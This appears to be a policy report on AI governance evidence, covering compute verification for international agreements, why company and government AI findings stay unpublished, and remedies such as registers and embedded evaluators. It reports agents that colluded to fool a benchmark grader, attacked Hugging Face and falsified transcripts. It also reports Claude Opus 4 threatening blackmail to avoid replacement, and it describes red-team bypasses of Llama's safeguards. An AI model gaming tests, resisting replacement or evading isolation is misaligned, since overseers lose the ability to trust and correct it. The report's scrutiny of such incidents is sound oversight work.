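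*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) added rough estimates of how feasible various methods are and how long they would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews, looked at how to combine methods in six layers so that they cover each other's weaknesses. It found that researchers had not yet examined many practical questions in detail.

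The technical problem for an inspector is to find every large data centre and then learn what each one is doing without learning the owner's secrets. IFP describes four methods for known data centres and proposes that intelligence agencies look for the rest.

| Method | How it would work | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre metering | Devices record signals such as power use, which differ between kinds of work | The operator disguises the pattern |
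| Verification built into chips | Secure hardware confirms limited facts about how someone used the chip | The owner tampers with the chip |
| Spot checks | An automatic system re-runs a small sample of past work and compares the results | The operator leaves work out of the records |
| AI inspectors | An AI system examines secret material, reports only whether there was a breach, and wipes its memory | One side doesn't trust the AI system |
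| Intelligence gathering | Agencies use satellite and infrared images, intercepted messages, informants and chip sales records | The agency finds the building but not what the chips are doing |

Spot checks are one reason some researchers are hopeful. Suppose an operator hides forbidden training in 1% of the pieces of work it has recorded, and an inspector re-runs 300 pieces chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 300 contains forbidden training is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A large data centre might record millions of pieces, so re-running 300 would take relatively little computation.

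The calculation assumes that the records are complete and that the inspector would recognise a forbidden piece by re-running it. But the same computation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to allow for small discrepancies, and a cheat can try to hide within that allowance. The check would also miss work done in an undeclared building.

IFP describes the field as in its infancy, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic counts. Most of the promising technologies don't yet exist as working prototypes. The cost of equipment is a large part of the problem, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions. If governments wanted a reliable agreement today, IFP thinks they would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

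### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

An open letter from AI company employees asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 employees eventually signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, which is less than asking for a slowdown now.

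The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had asked Congress eight years earlier to measure AI progress. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* names several other senior researchers. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

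IFP criticised the letter for not justifying its claims and for using "pacing" so loosely that it could mean many policies. This vagueness matters for research because different policies need different tools to check compliance. A power meter might help check that nobody trains a model above a certain size. It would be less useful for checking how much research a company has handed over to its own AI systems, because it could hardly show whether a person or an AI system had chosen an experiment.

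IFP proposes speeding up the work with a consortium of government and industry, prizes for well-defined problems, and a contest. In the contest, teams would make mock agreements about small computing clusters and win money for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. The contest is a good idea because people who design a safeguard are rarely the best judges of whether it can be defeated.

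IFP also wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to run a programme modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to monitor Soviet compliance with the nuclear test ban of 1963. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, partly because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The scope of the ban therefore depended partly on what the two sides could verify, and the same may be true of agreements on AI.

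Governments have shown some interest in overseeing AI but have not settled on limits that anyone would need to verify. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU supports a plan, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 more countries, for an international organisation to watch over AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax."

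*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for outside evaluators and for a waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Evaluators working inside a company can inspect records and question staff, so they could start long before secure chips exist. They would be less useful to a government that wanted to check on a rival state.

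### Which answers could governments use?

Training computation is a weaker measure of danger than a laboratory trial, but it is the only one of these answers that became part of a law. Companies can calculate it from existing records before a model exists, and the AI Act specifies what must happen when a model crosses the threshold, so officials don't have to interpret anything. This convenience also makes it easy to keep a bad threshold, as the delay in updating the European one suggests.

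The biology trial measured something closer to what a minister wants to know. But its estimate covered a wide range, the models it tested were already going out of date, and no government had said how much uplift would make it act. More participants would narrow the range, and the result would be easier to use if governments announced a threshold in advance.

Verification research has to produce working equipment, so partial results help negotiators much less than rough estimates help regulators. Researchers also don't know which limits they will have to verify. IFP puts defining these verification goals first among its consortium's tasks. That seems sensible, but companies and governments may be unwilling to discuss limits they haven't yet decided to accept.

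Heim and Koessler meant the compute threshold to be a first filter, followed by tests of what each model can do. In biology, Hong and colleagues' test took eight weeks in a laboratory and about six more months to publish. Nobody could run such a thorough test on each of the tens of models that now exceed the EU threshold, so regulators will have to rely on quicker, less direct tests.

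## Why do so many answers stay unpublished?

Every study described so far reached the public, though some came late or left out details. Other answers stay with the people who found them. An AI company may already have tried its own system on benefit claims and learned that it fails when documents contradict each other. The minister planning a retraining scheme would want to know this. But the company might prefer to keep the result quiet, or its engineers might have fixed the fault without writing anything down.

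The causes depend largely on who holds the answer, and some are much better supported than others. In the table, a cause is "documented" if a public record or someone responsible for the decision confirms it, and "reported" if the evidence comes from journalists' sources or from claims that nobody has independently confirmed. A cause is "conjectured" if the motive is plain but no known case shows that it kept a particular answer private.

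| Who holds the answer | Documented | Reported | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Internal review before publication | Protecting trade secrets; avoiding findings that look bad | Fear of lawsuits; the work of writing up |
| Governments | Classification; political timing and lost records in Britain | Political timing in the United States | Confidentiality agreements with AI developers |
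| Universities and think tanks | Little reward for null results | Companies' power to approve partners' papers | Deadlines too short for peer review; answers given in private |

### Trade secrets

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The staff described stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy, and said the company wanted to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that research the company considers strategic must now wait six months before publication.

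One researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it described. After seeing a rival build on its published research, a company has good reason to be more careful about what it publishes.

This kind of secrecy mostly protects methods, but policymakers usually need only results. The minister wants to know how often a system misjudges a claim and doesn't need to know how engineers trained it. Results are harder to separate from methods when they help competitors, for example by revealing that a certain approach works. The company may also have replaced the model by the end of a six-month wait.

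The scientists also described decisions that protecting methods does not explain. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing less well, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. The first looks like concern for reputation. The second is odd, since publishing a rival's weaknesses would seem to help Google, though managers may have wanted to avoid a public fight. The account comes from seven sources, some of whom still worked at DeepMind, so it is more reliable than the word of one unhappy former employee, but outsiders cannot check which papers they meant.

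### Findings that make the company look bad

Labour ministers want to know how many jobs AI will take, and OpenAI employs economists who can study the question with data that outsiders lack. In December 2025 Wired reported that the company had become reluctant to publish their findings when the news was bad. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Tom Cunningham left the economics team that September, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. He wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a conflict between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm." At least one colleague had also left. Wired's anonymous sources thought the company preferred findings like its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

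According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, a former Clinton aide known for damage control. An economist in that position might well expect trouble over a paper on mass unemployment, though the reporting line doesn't show that Lehane ever stopped one.

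OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, but a larger team can publish more papers and still leave out the unwelcome ones. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but added that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes because it puts AI into the world. That might mean publishing a problem together with a remedy, or delaying publication until there is one. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI held back, so the evidence points only to a tendency, and most of it comes from anonymous sources.

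Four months after Wired's story, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. So the company does publish research on job losses. OpenAI also cautioned that AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. That caution is sound economics, but it also suits OpenAI's interests, and nobody outside the company can tell whether its economists had to leave anything out.

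Executives can also object to research they don't control. In 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a CSET paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. That November, The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reprimanded her and told colleagues the paper was dangerous to the company while a federal regulator was investigating OpenAI. CSET had already published the paper, but OpenAI's researchers could conclude from the episode that publishing criticism of the company risks a reprimand.

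Both eWeek and Gizmodo mention the earlier departure of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. His own account, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), is milder than theirs and does not accuse the company of burying unfavourable findings. He wrote that people inside OpenAI reviewed its work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable for a business and had helped write several versions of the company's policy, but for him the limits had "become too much."

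Brundage gave other reasons for leaving too, and could not say which mattered most. He had done much of what he set out to do, he lacked time for topics he considered important, and he wanted to be less biased. He also pointed out that people often dismiss claims of rapid AI progress as hype when they come from industry. A researcher with an urgent answer for policymakers may therefore want to leave the company before giving it, even if nobody is stopping her. But she then loses access to some of the evidence, as Brundage acknowledged.

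### Lawsuits and the work of writing up

A company also has legal reasons to keep its evidence private. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that detailed records of how people use a model can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and that no company wants to publicize such liabilities. They count nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers. Character.ai, which makes chatbot companions, faces claims that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

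Once a company has studied a harm, it can no longer claim ignorance. Gizmodo mentions a New York Times report accusing OpenAI of building addictive chatbots despite knowing they could damage people's mental health. An internal study would make such an accusation easier to prove in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to publish the study, or not to do it at all. This motive is plausible, but Strauss and colleagues do not identify a study that lawyers stopped.

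The time needed to write up results may explain a large share of unpublished work. Engineers can act on a rough internal result within a day, but outsiders need a readable account of the methods and checks. Writing one takes weeks that a product team would rather spend on the next model. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch, which would leave little time for writing papers. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work was unpublished and that the company should do more to release it.

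Reorganisations can also keep answers unpublished. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company broke up the AGI Readiness team he had led, and he was still arranging for another team to take over some of its projects. A half-finished paper is unlikely to be published if the team that takes it over has other priorities, though nobody has shown that this happened to any of Brundage's.

### What a count of papers can show

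Strauss and colleagues tried to measure what companies leave out by counting what they publish. They compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with its share. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

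They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as hospitals, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 67 corporate papers (4%) matched, compared with 217 academic papers (6%). The table gives four of the eight groups.

| Subject | Corporate papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 |
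| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |

The difference between 4% and 6% is small. University researchers also wrote little about these subjects, even though they have no chatbot to protect, so commercial embarrassment cannot be the main reason for the shortage. It may explain some of the difference between the two groups, since companies wrote particularly little about misinformation and medicine.

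The last row suggests otherwise. A chatbot that invents facts embarrasses its maker, yet companies published on such errors at about twice the academic rate, relative to their total output. Perhaps this is because customers complain about wrong answers much more than about being persuaded or flattered. If so, companies publish on faults they want to fix and neglect harms that don't hurt their business, and the problem is more what they choose to study than what they hide.

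Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents that companies release alongside new models, although these contain many of the companies' results on dangerous abilities. Their keyword search also misses any paper that uses other words. Most importantly, a count of published papers cannot show whether a company withheld research or nobody did it.

Data from Strauss and colleagues show that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This fits what DeepMind's scientists told the Financial Times. But Strauss and colleagues note that DeepMind was also turning from a research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models. People building a product have less time to write papers.

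### Classified and politically awkward results

Governments can keep an answer secret by law. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models to see whether they could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic stated in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results, and that the agency gives even Anthropic only high-level measures and guidance.

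AI institutes also test models under agreements with the companies that make them, and those agreements may limit what the institutes can publish. In May 2024 the UK institute released results for five leading models but identified them only by colours. The public learned that safeguards were easy to get round, but someone choosing between the models could not tell which results belonged to which model. The institute may have wanted to keep the developers' cooperation, though that is a guess.

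Political pressure reportedly kept the best-known American example unpublished. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave, an exercise known as red-teaming. NIST ran it with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that works on AI safety. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on a Wired investigation, the teams found 139 new ways past the safeguards of Meta's Llama model and three other companies' products. Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu.

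The participants were also testing NIST's own guidance on AI risks, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use, which a standards agency should want to know. The organisers completed a report, but NIST had not released it when Wired published its story in August 2025.

Several people told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was a reason. But a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, so the change of government may have been only the last of several obstacles. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. It is well established that the report stayed unpublished, but the explanations come from unnamed sources who did not entirely agree.

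In July 2025, the month before Wired's story, the Trump administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing and for changes to the guidance that the participants had tried out. So some officials wanted such work while the report remained unreleased.

### Delay and disorder in Whitehall

Britain has better evidence, though not about AI, because an outside inquiry asked government departments directly. In *Missing Evidence* (2016), Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge, examined research that the government had commissioned from universities and other outsiders. He carried out the inquiry for Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for openness about evidence. He found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed its publication.

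One cause was "the Grid," a schedule the prime minister's advisers use to control the timing of announcements across government. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told Sedley that a 200-page report on mental health had to wait because two of its pages, which linked depression to the recession, clashed with a big speech on the economy. A report on animal research had to wait because it clashed with the prime minister's week of announcements on Alzheimer's disease.

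A delay of a few months can keep research out of a policy debate, as happened with evidence on alcohol pricing. In March 2013 a team at Sheffield University gave ministers a draft estimate that a minimum price of 45p per unit would, after ten years, prevent about 625 deaths a year. The team estimated that an alternative, a ban on selling alcohol below cost, would prevent about 15. The public saw these figures in July, on the day the government rejected the minimum price and chose the ban. The researchers said that nobody had barred them from publishing and that they had agreed from the outset to wait for the government's response.

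In other cases the two sides disagree about the cause. The environment department blamed peer review for the late publication of a study on food banks. The researchers said that the first review was positive and that officials then raised concerns about what the findings meant for policy. An official who wants to delay a report can always ask for another review, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that from ordinary diligence.

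Sedley also found a great deal of disorder. He asked 26 departments and other public bodies what research they had commissioned. Seven replied that their records were scattered across so many places that they could not answer within the cost limit for such requests, generally £600. These included the Treasury, the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the department that ran the national science budget. If the official who ordered a study moves on before anyone publishes it, the department may forget that the study exists, a problem Sedley called "ghost research."

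In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, took disorder to be the Sedley inquiry's main finding and thought it would surprise nobody who had worked in government. The government took some comfort from the inquiry. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government-commissioned Research Debate* (2017), Lord Young of Cookham told Parliament that the problem Sedley had identified "was not suppression but delay." He quoted the chief medical officer's view that delays to medical research were no longer a major problem. That was fair for medicine, where the health department kept a public database, but it is weak evidence about the departments that had no list. Sedley had also written that delay can do as much damage as suppression.

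Two of his observations may help to explain the American case. Witnesses suggested that a new government sometimes archives its predecessor's research without publishing it. The economist Jonathan Portes also warned that ministers may not commission a report if they cannot control when it appears. A minister who expects an embarrassing answer to a question about AI can avoid asking it.

### Results that academics never write up

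University researchers can publish nearly anything, but they have little reason to publish some of their results. In 2014 the political scientists Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits traced 221 experiments run through a programme that conducts surveys for social scientists. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the unpublished null results never reached a journal, because researchers expected rejection or lost interest.

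AI researchers probably behave similarly. Suppose a university team finds that an AI system makes no difference to how quickly caseworkers settle claims. The minister would find that very useful, but journal editors might find it dull, and a hiring committee would probably give more credit for a new training method than for a careful test in one benefits office. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a null result can still be published, but governments and companies were watching that subject closely.

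Peer review can take months when an official needs an answer within days, but it explains less than it seems to, because researchers can release a working paper first. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports on papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which distributes most leading American economists' early work. Two months into the covid pandemic, nearly a third of them were about the pandemic's effects. In 2024 the bureau still issued more papers on covid than on AI. Economists can evidently publish quickly on a policy question when enough of them are working on it, so published answers about AI are scarce partly because too few studies are being done.

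Some of the economists who might write those studies now work for the companies they would be studying. Exame lists Chatterji at OpenAI, Anton Korinek at Anthropic and Alex Imas at Google DeepMind. Total pay for senior researchers can reach $925,000 a year, and the companies offer better data and access to policymakers. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, said he hoped the companies wanted economists for more than promoting their views. Strauss and colleagues say that academics who stay in universities but use company data through partnerships typically need the company's approval to publish, but they don't say how often a company has refused.

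Think tanks and academics also answer questions in memos, phone calls and private briefings. An official can be more candid about what she doesn't know when the conversation isn't recorded, and the expert may avoid publishing the answer in order to be invited back. In Britain, advice to ministers is protected from disclosure even in court, according to Sedley, so findings included in that advice are hard to obtain later. For AI, this explanation is conjecture, because nobody keeps a list of private briefings.

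### When a finding is dangerous

Some answers should stay at least partly private because publishing them could help someone cause harm. True findings of this kind are called information hazards. For example, if an uplift study showed that AI had helped novices grow a dangerous virus, an attacker could use the exact prompts and laboratory steps. Withholding those details would help protect the public, whereas secrecy motivated by embarrassment or commercial rivalry serves the organisation holding the answer.

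The dangerous part can usually be separated from what policymakers need. A minister needs to know how many novices succeeded, with and without AI, and can leave the recipe to a few cleared experts. The same is true of much of the unpublished NIST report. Unlike the successful prompts, the number of weaknesses and the vague categories in the guidance would help regulators without helping an attacker.

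The standard procedure in computer security is for researchers to tell the maker about a flaw and publish the details after it is fixed. This works fairly well when a company runs the AI model on its own machines, but badly for a downloadable model like Llama, because Meta cannot fix copies already on other people's computers. A researcher who finds a serious weakness in such a model may have to withhold the details for years, or indefinitely.

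Publishing the overall result can also be hazardous. If a government announced that one model was far better than the others at helping with biological weapons, it would tell attackers which model to use. That would be a good reason to identify models by colour rather than by name, at least until the developer had improved its safeguards.

Biologists have argued about such a case in public. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave key details out of two papers on how bird flu could spread between ferrets. The researchers revised the papers, and the following March the board voted to support publishing both, unanimously for one and 12 to six for the other. Critics still disagree about whether publishing them was wise, but the public knew that the papers existed, who wanted to restrict them and why.

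An AI company can also decide, without outside review, that a result is too dangerous to publish. Details that would help an attacker often help a competitor too, so a manager may sincerely call a paper dangerous when the company's real concern is the paper's commercial value. Withholding a result as an information hazard is therefore most convincing when the organisation discloses that it is withholding something and someone with no stake in the product has seen the full result.

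### How often does it happen?

Nobody knows what share of answers stays private, because nobody has a list of all the answers. Franco and her colleagues could count missing papers only because the survey programme kept a record of every experiment it ran. AI companies publish no such record, and several British departments could not produce one. If one company finished 22 studies in a year and another finished 200, but each published 20, they would look equally open to outsiders.

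The claim that AI companies often withhold findings therefore rests on leaks, departures and interviews, which are a biased sample. People who resign over a blocked paper are more likely to talk to a reporter than people whose papers were published, and reporters have little reason to cover routine publication. This makes withholding look more common than it is.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because staff who are content to keep a finding private don't leak it, and those who object may be afraid to speak. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, with their shares at stake. The company then said it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. While the promise was in force, a former employee's silence was not evidence that they had nothing to report. The two biases may not cancel out,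 and there is no way to tell which is larger.

Institutions do not always withhold unwelcome results. The UK AI Security Institute publicised the weakness of AI safeguards, and METR publicly corrected its own time-horizon estimates. The trial by Hong and colleagues was also published, even though an industry body had helped to pay for it, but this is a weaker example because a finding of no clear uplift was hardly bad news for the industry.

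Companies can hurt themselves by publishing what they find. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test scenario, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. No law required the company to run the test or describe the outcome. Much of the press coverage treated the behaviour as peculiar to Claude, until Anthropic tested models from several other developers the following month and found that many would do the same. Managers at those companies could see that Anthropic had taken most of the bad publicity for a problem their own models shared.

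## What is lost when answers stay private, and what could bring them out?

When Anthropic disclosed that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, every other developer learned what to look for. Otherwise, each of them would have had to think of a similar test and pay to run it. Repeating a study can be expensive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits to study the break-in at Hugging Face. Some repetition is useful because it exposes mistakes, but only if researchers know about the first study and can compare the results.

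Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking companies' claims, such as Anthropic's figure for how much of its AI research Claude leads. A minister can only accept the figure or ignore it. This hurts honest companies too, because outsiders can't tell a careful estimate from an inflated one.

### How sound studies can add up to a misleading record

Suppose ten equally sound studies ask whether an AI system speeds up benefit claims. Five find that claims take 10% less time and five find that they take 10% more, so on average the system makes no difference. The organisations that hold the results publish all five favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones.

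The minister now reads six studies, and five (83%) favour the system. Their average time saving is (5 × 10 − 10) ÷ 6, or about 6.7%. Every study is honest and competent, so she would not find the problem by scrutinising them one at a time. More research would not help either. If there were 100 studies and the same pattern of publication, she would read 60, get the same 6.7%, and be more confident in it.

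If she knew that only one unfavourable study in five becomes public, she could count the one she has as five, but she is unlikely to know that. With even a bare list of the ten studies, though, she could see that four are missing and work out that the true share of favourable results is between 50% and 90%.

Researchers have measured this problem in medicine. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, published 11 in a form that made the drug look effective, and published three as failures. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the regulator considered 51% positive.

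### What confidentiality buys

Researchers often agree to confidentiality in exchange for access. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In return, METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, which companies usually keep private. METR explained the arrangement at the top of its post, so readers at least knew that the company had approved the text.

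Privacy can also help people speak freely about failures, and a company may look harder for faults if it doesn't have to announce each one. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, warned that a reporting scheme could discourage companies from running tests that might reveal risks. They suggested assuring companies that officials would use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps protecting the companies from liability.

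Private answers are also faster. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a first report within about a week of arriving, and the public version came out three weeks later. Some details also stay private because they would help attackers or rivals. Evaluators keep their test questions secret too, because a company that has seen them can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores ways to use cryptography and secure hardware so that neither side has to reveal everything to the other.

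These are much better reasons for withholding a study's details than for hiding the fact that it took place.

### Ways to bring answers out

| Remedy | What comes out | Who receives it | Who checks it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports to government | Test results and plans for training | A few officials | Often nobody | Companies can stop whenever they like |
| Legal duties | Risk policies, incident reports, documents on request | The public for some, officials for the rest | A regulator or auditor | Compliance work, and answers that go no further than the law requires |
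| Outside evaluators who can publish | Findings from the company's own records | The public | The evaluators | Staff time, computing and some loss of independence |
| Redacted or delayed publication | Part of a finding, or all of it later | The public | Someone who has seen the full version | Missing or outdated evidence |
| Public register of studies | The existence of each study | The public | Anyone who compares it with what appears | Clerical work, and an incentive not to start awkward studies |

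Mulani and Whittlestone proposed in 2023, just after three AI companies had promised the British government early access to their models, that companies send a small government team reports before, during and after each large training run. The first would ideally arrive a month before the run. The reports would list the computation the developer planned to use and every test it had run, with the results. Ministers would have learned of a new capability before the public encountered it. The team would have cost little, since it needed only a policy manager and two experts. But the public would have seen only what officials chose to pass on, and a company could have left out anything it wanted to hide.

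EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to give the EU's AI Office technical documentation on request. The European Commission can now fine them for refusing or for supplying false information, and it issued its first binding requests in August 2026. But the officials who receive the answers have to protect trade secrets, so little of what they learn may become public.

American states have relied more on publication. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report certain serious incidents to the state. IFP notes that the frameworks must cover models a company uses only internally, but neither law requires anything specific about automated AI research. By IFP's reading, neither would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Illinois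 will require audits from 2028, which can show whether a company follows its framework, something readers can't tell from the framework itself.

A lawsuit can make a company hand over records that no reporting law covers, though the case may take years and a judge may seal the records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control."

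Researchers can also test a released model without permission, though they may break its terms of use. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted "safe harbours" to protect such researchers from legal action. This protection would cost little and would give the company no say over what researchers publish. It would not help anyone study training data, internal models or an incident inside a company.

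Delaying publication makes sense when a finding describes a problem the company can fix. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix problems before publication. But the delay needs a firm limit. According to several estimates, the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months. If that is right, then by the time a finding is published six months late, newer systems can handle tasks nearly three times as long as the system it describes could.

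A public register is the only remedy here that directly addresses the minister's four missing studies. Whoever commissions a study would record its question and start date before knowing the answer. Sedley recommended a central register of research commissioned by the British government, which has since opened a public registry of its evaluations. Experience with drug trials suggests that a register works when registration is required. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and American law later required registration for most trials of drugs that companies were already selling or seeking approval to sell.

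AI companies face no such pressure, and they run so many quick internal tests that registering all of them would be impractical. A regulator could start with the studies a company cites as evidence that a model is safe, and any others it began on the same question. Someone with access to the company would still have to check that the list was complete.

### What outsiders could see of the Hugging Face attack

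The report by Wijk and colleagues shows how much outsiders can publish from a company's own records. Hjalmar Wijk works with Cotra at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI gave them computing credits but did not pay them. It first invited them for two days. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and they went back for two more days. In their second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set.

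They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and they worked together on ways to fool the grading program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how that program worked. A regulator can use these findings, which suggest that a faulty test can set off dangerous behaviour and that a company should not assume its agents are isolated because it intended them to be.

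The researchers were unusually open about what they could not do:

- OpenAI chose the dates they examined. Earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes were all out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, where the private report had more than 100, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others.
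- They had too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
- The agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale.

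The report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to include, and it tells readers who cannot see the missing text whether people who have seen it think it matters. It still depends on their judgement. They knew that a harsh report might lead companies to keep outsiders away after the next incident, and they admit that this affected decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

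According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Because training was out of scope, the August report could describe in detail what the agents did, but not how they became inclined to do it.

### Have the embedded evaluators started work?

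In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

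Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In October Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty's ties to Anthropic through Accenture conflict with that standard.

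OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each will examine and the restriction most likely to matter to the public.

| Assessor | Subject | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
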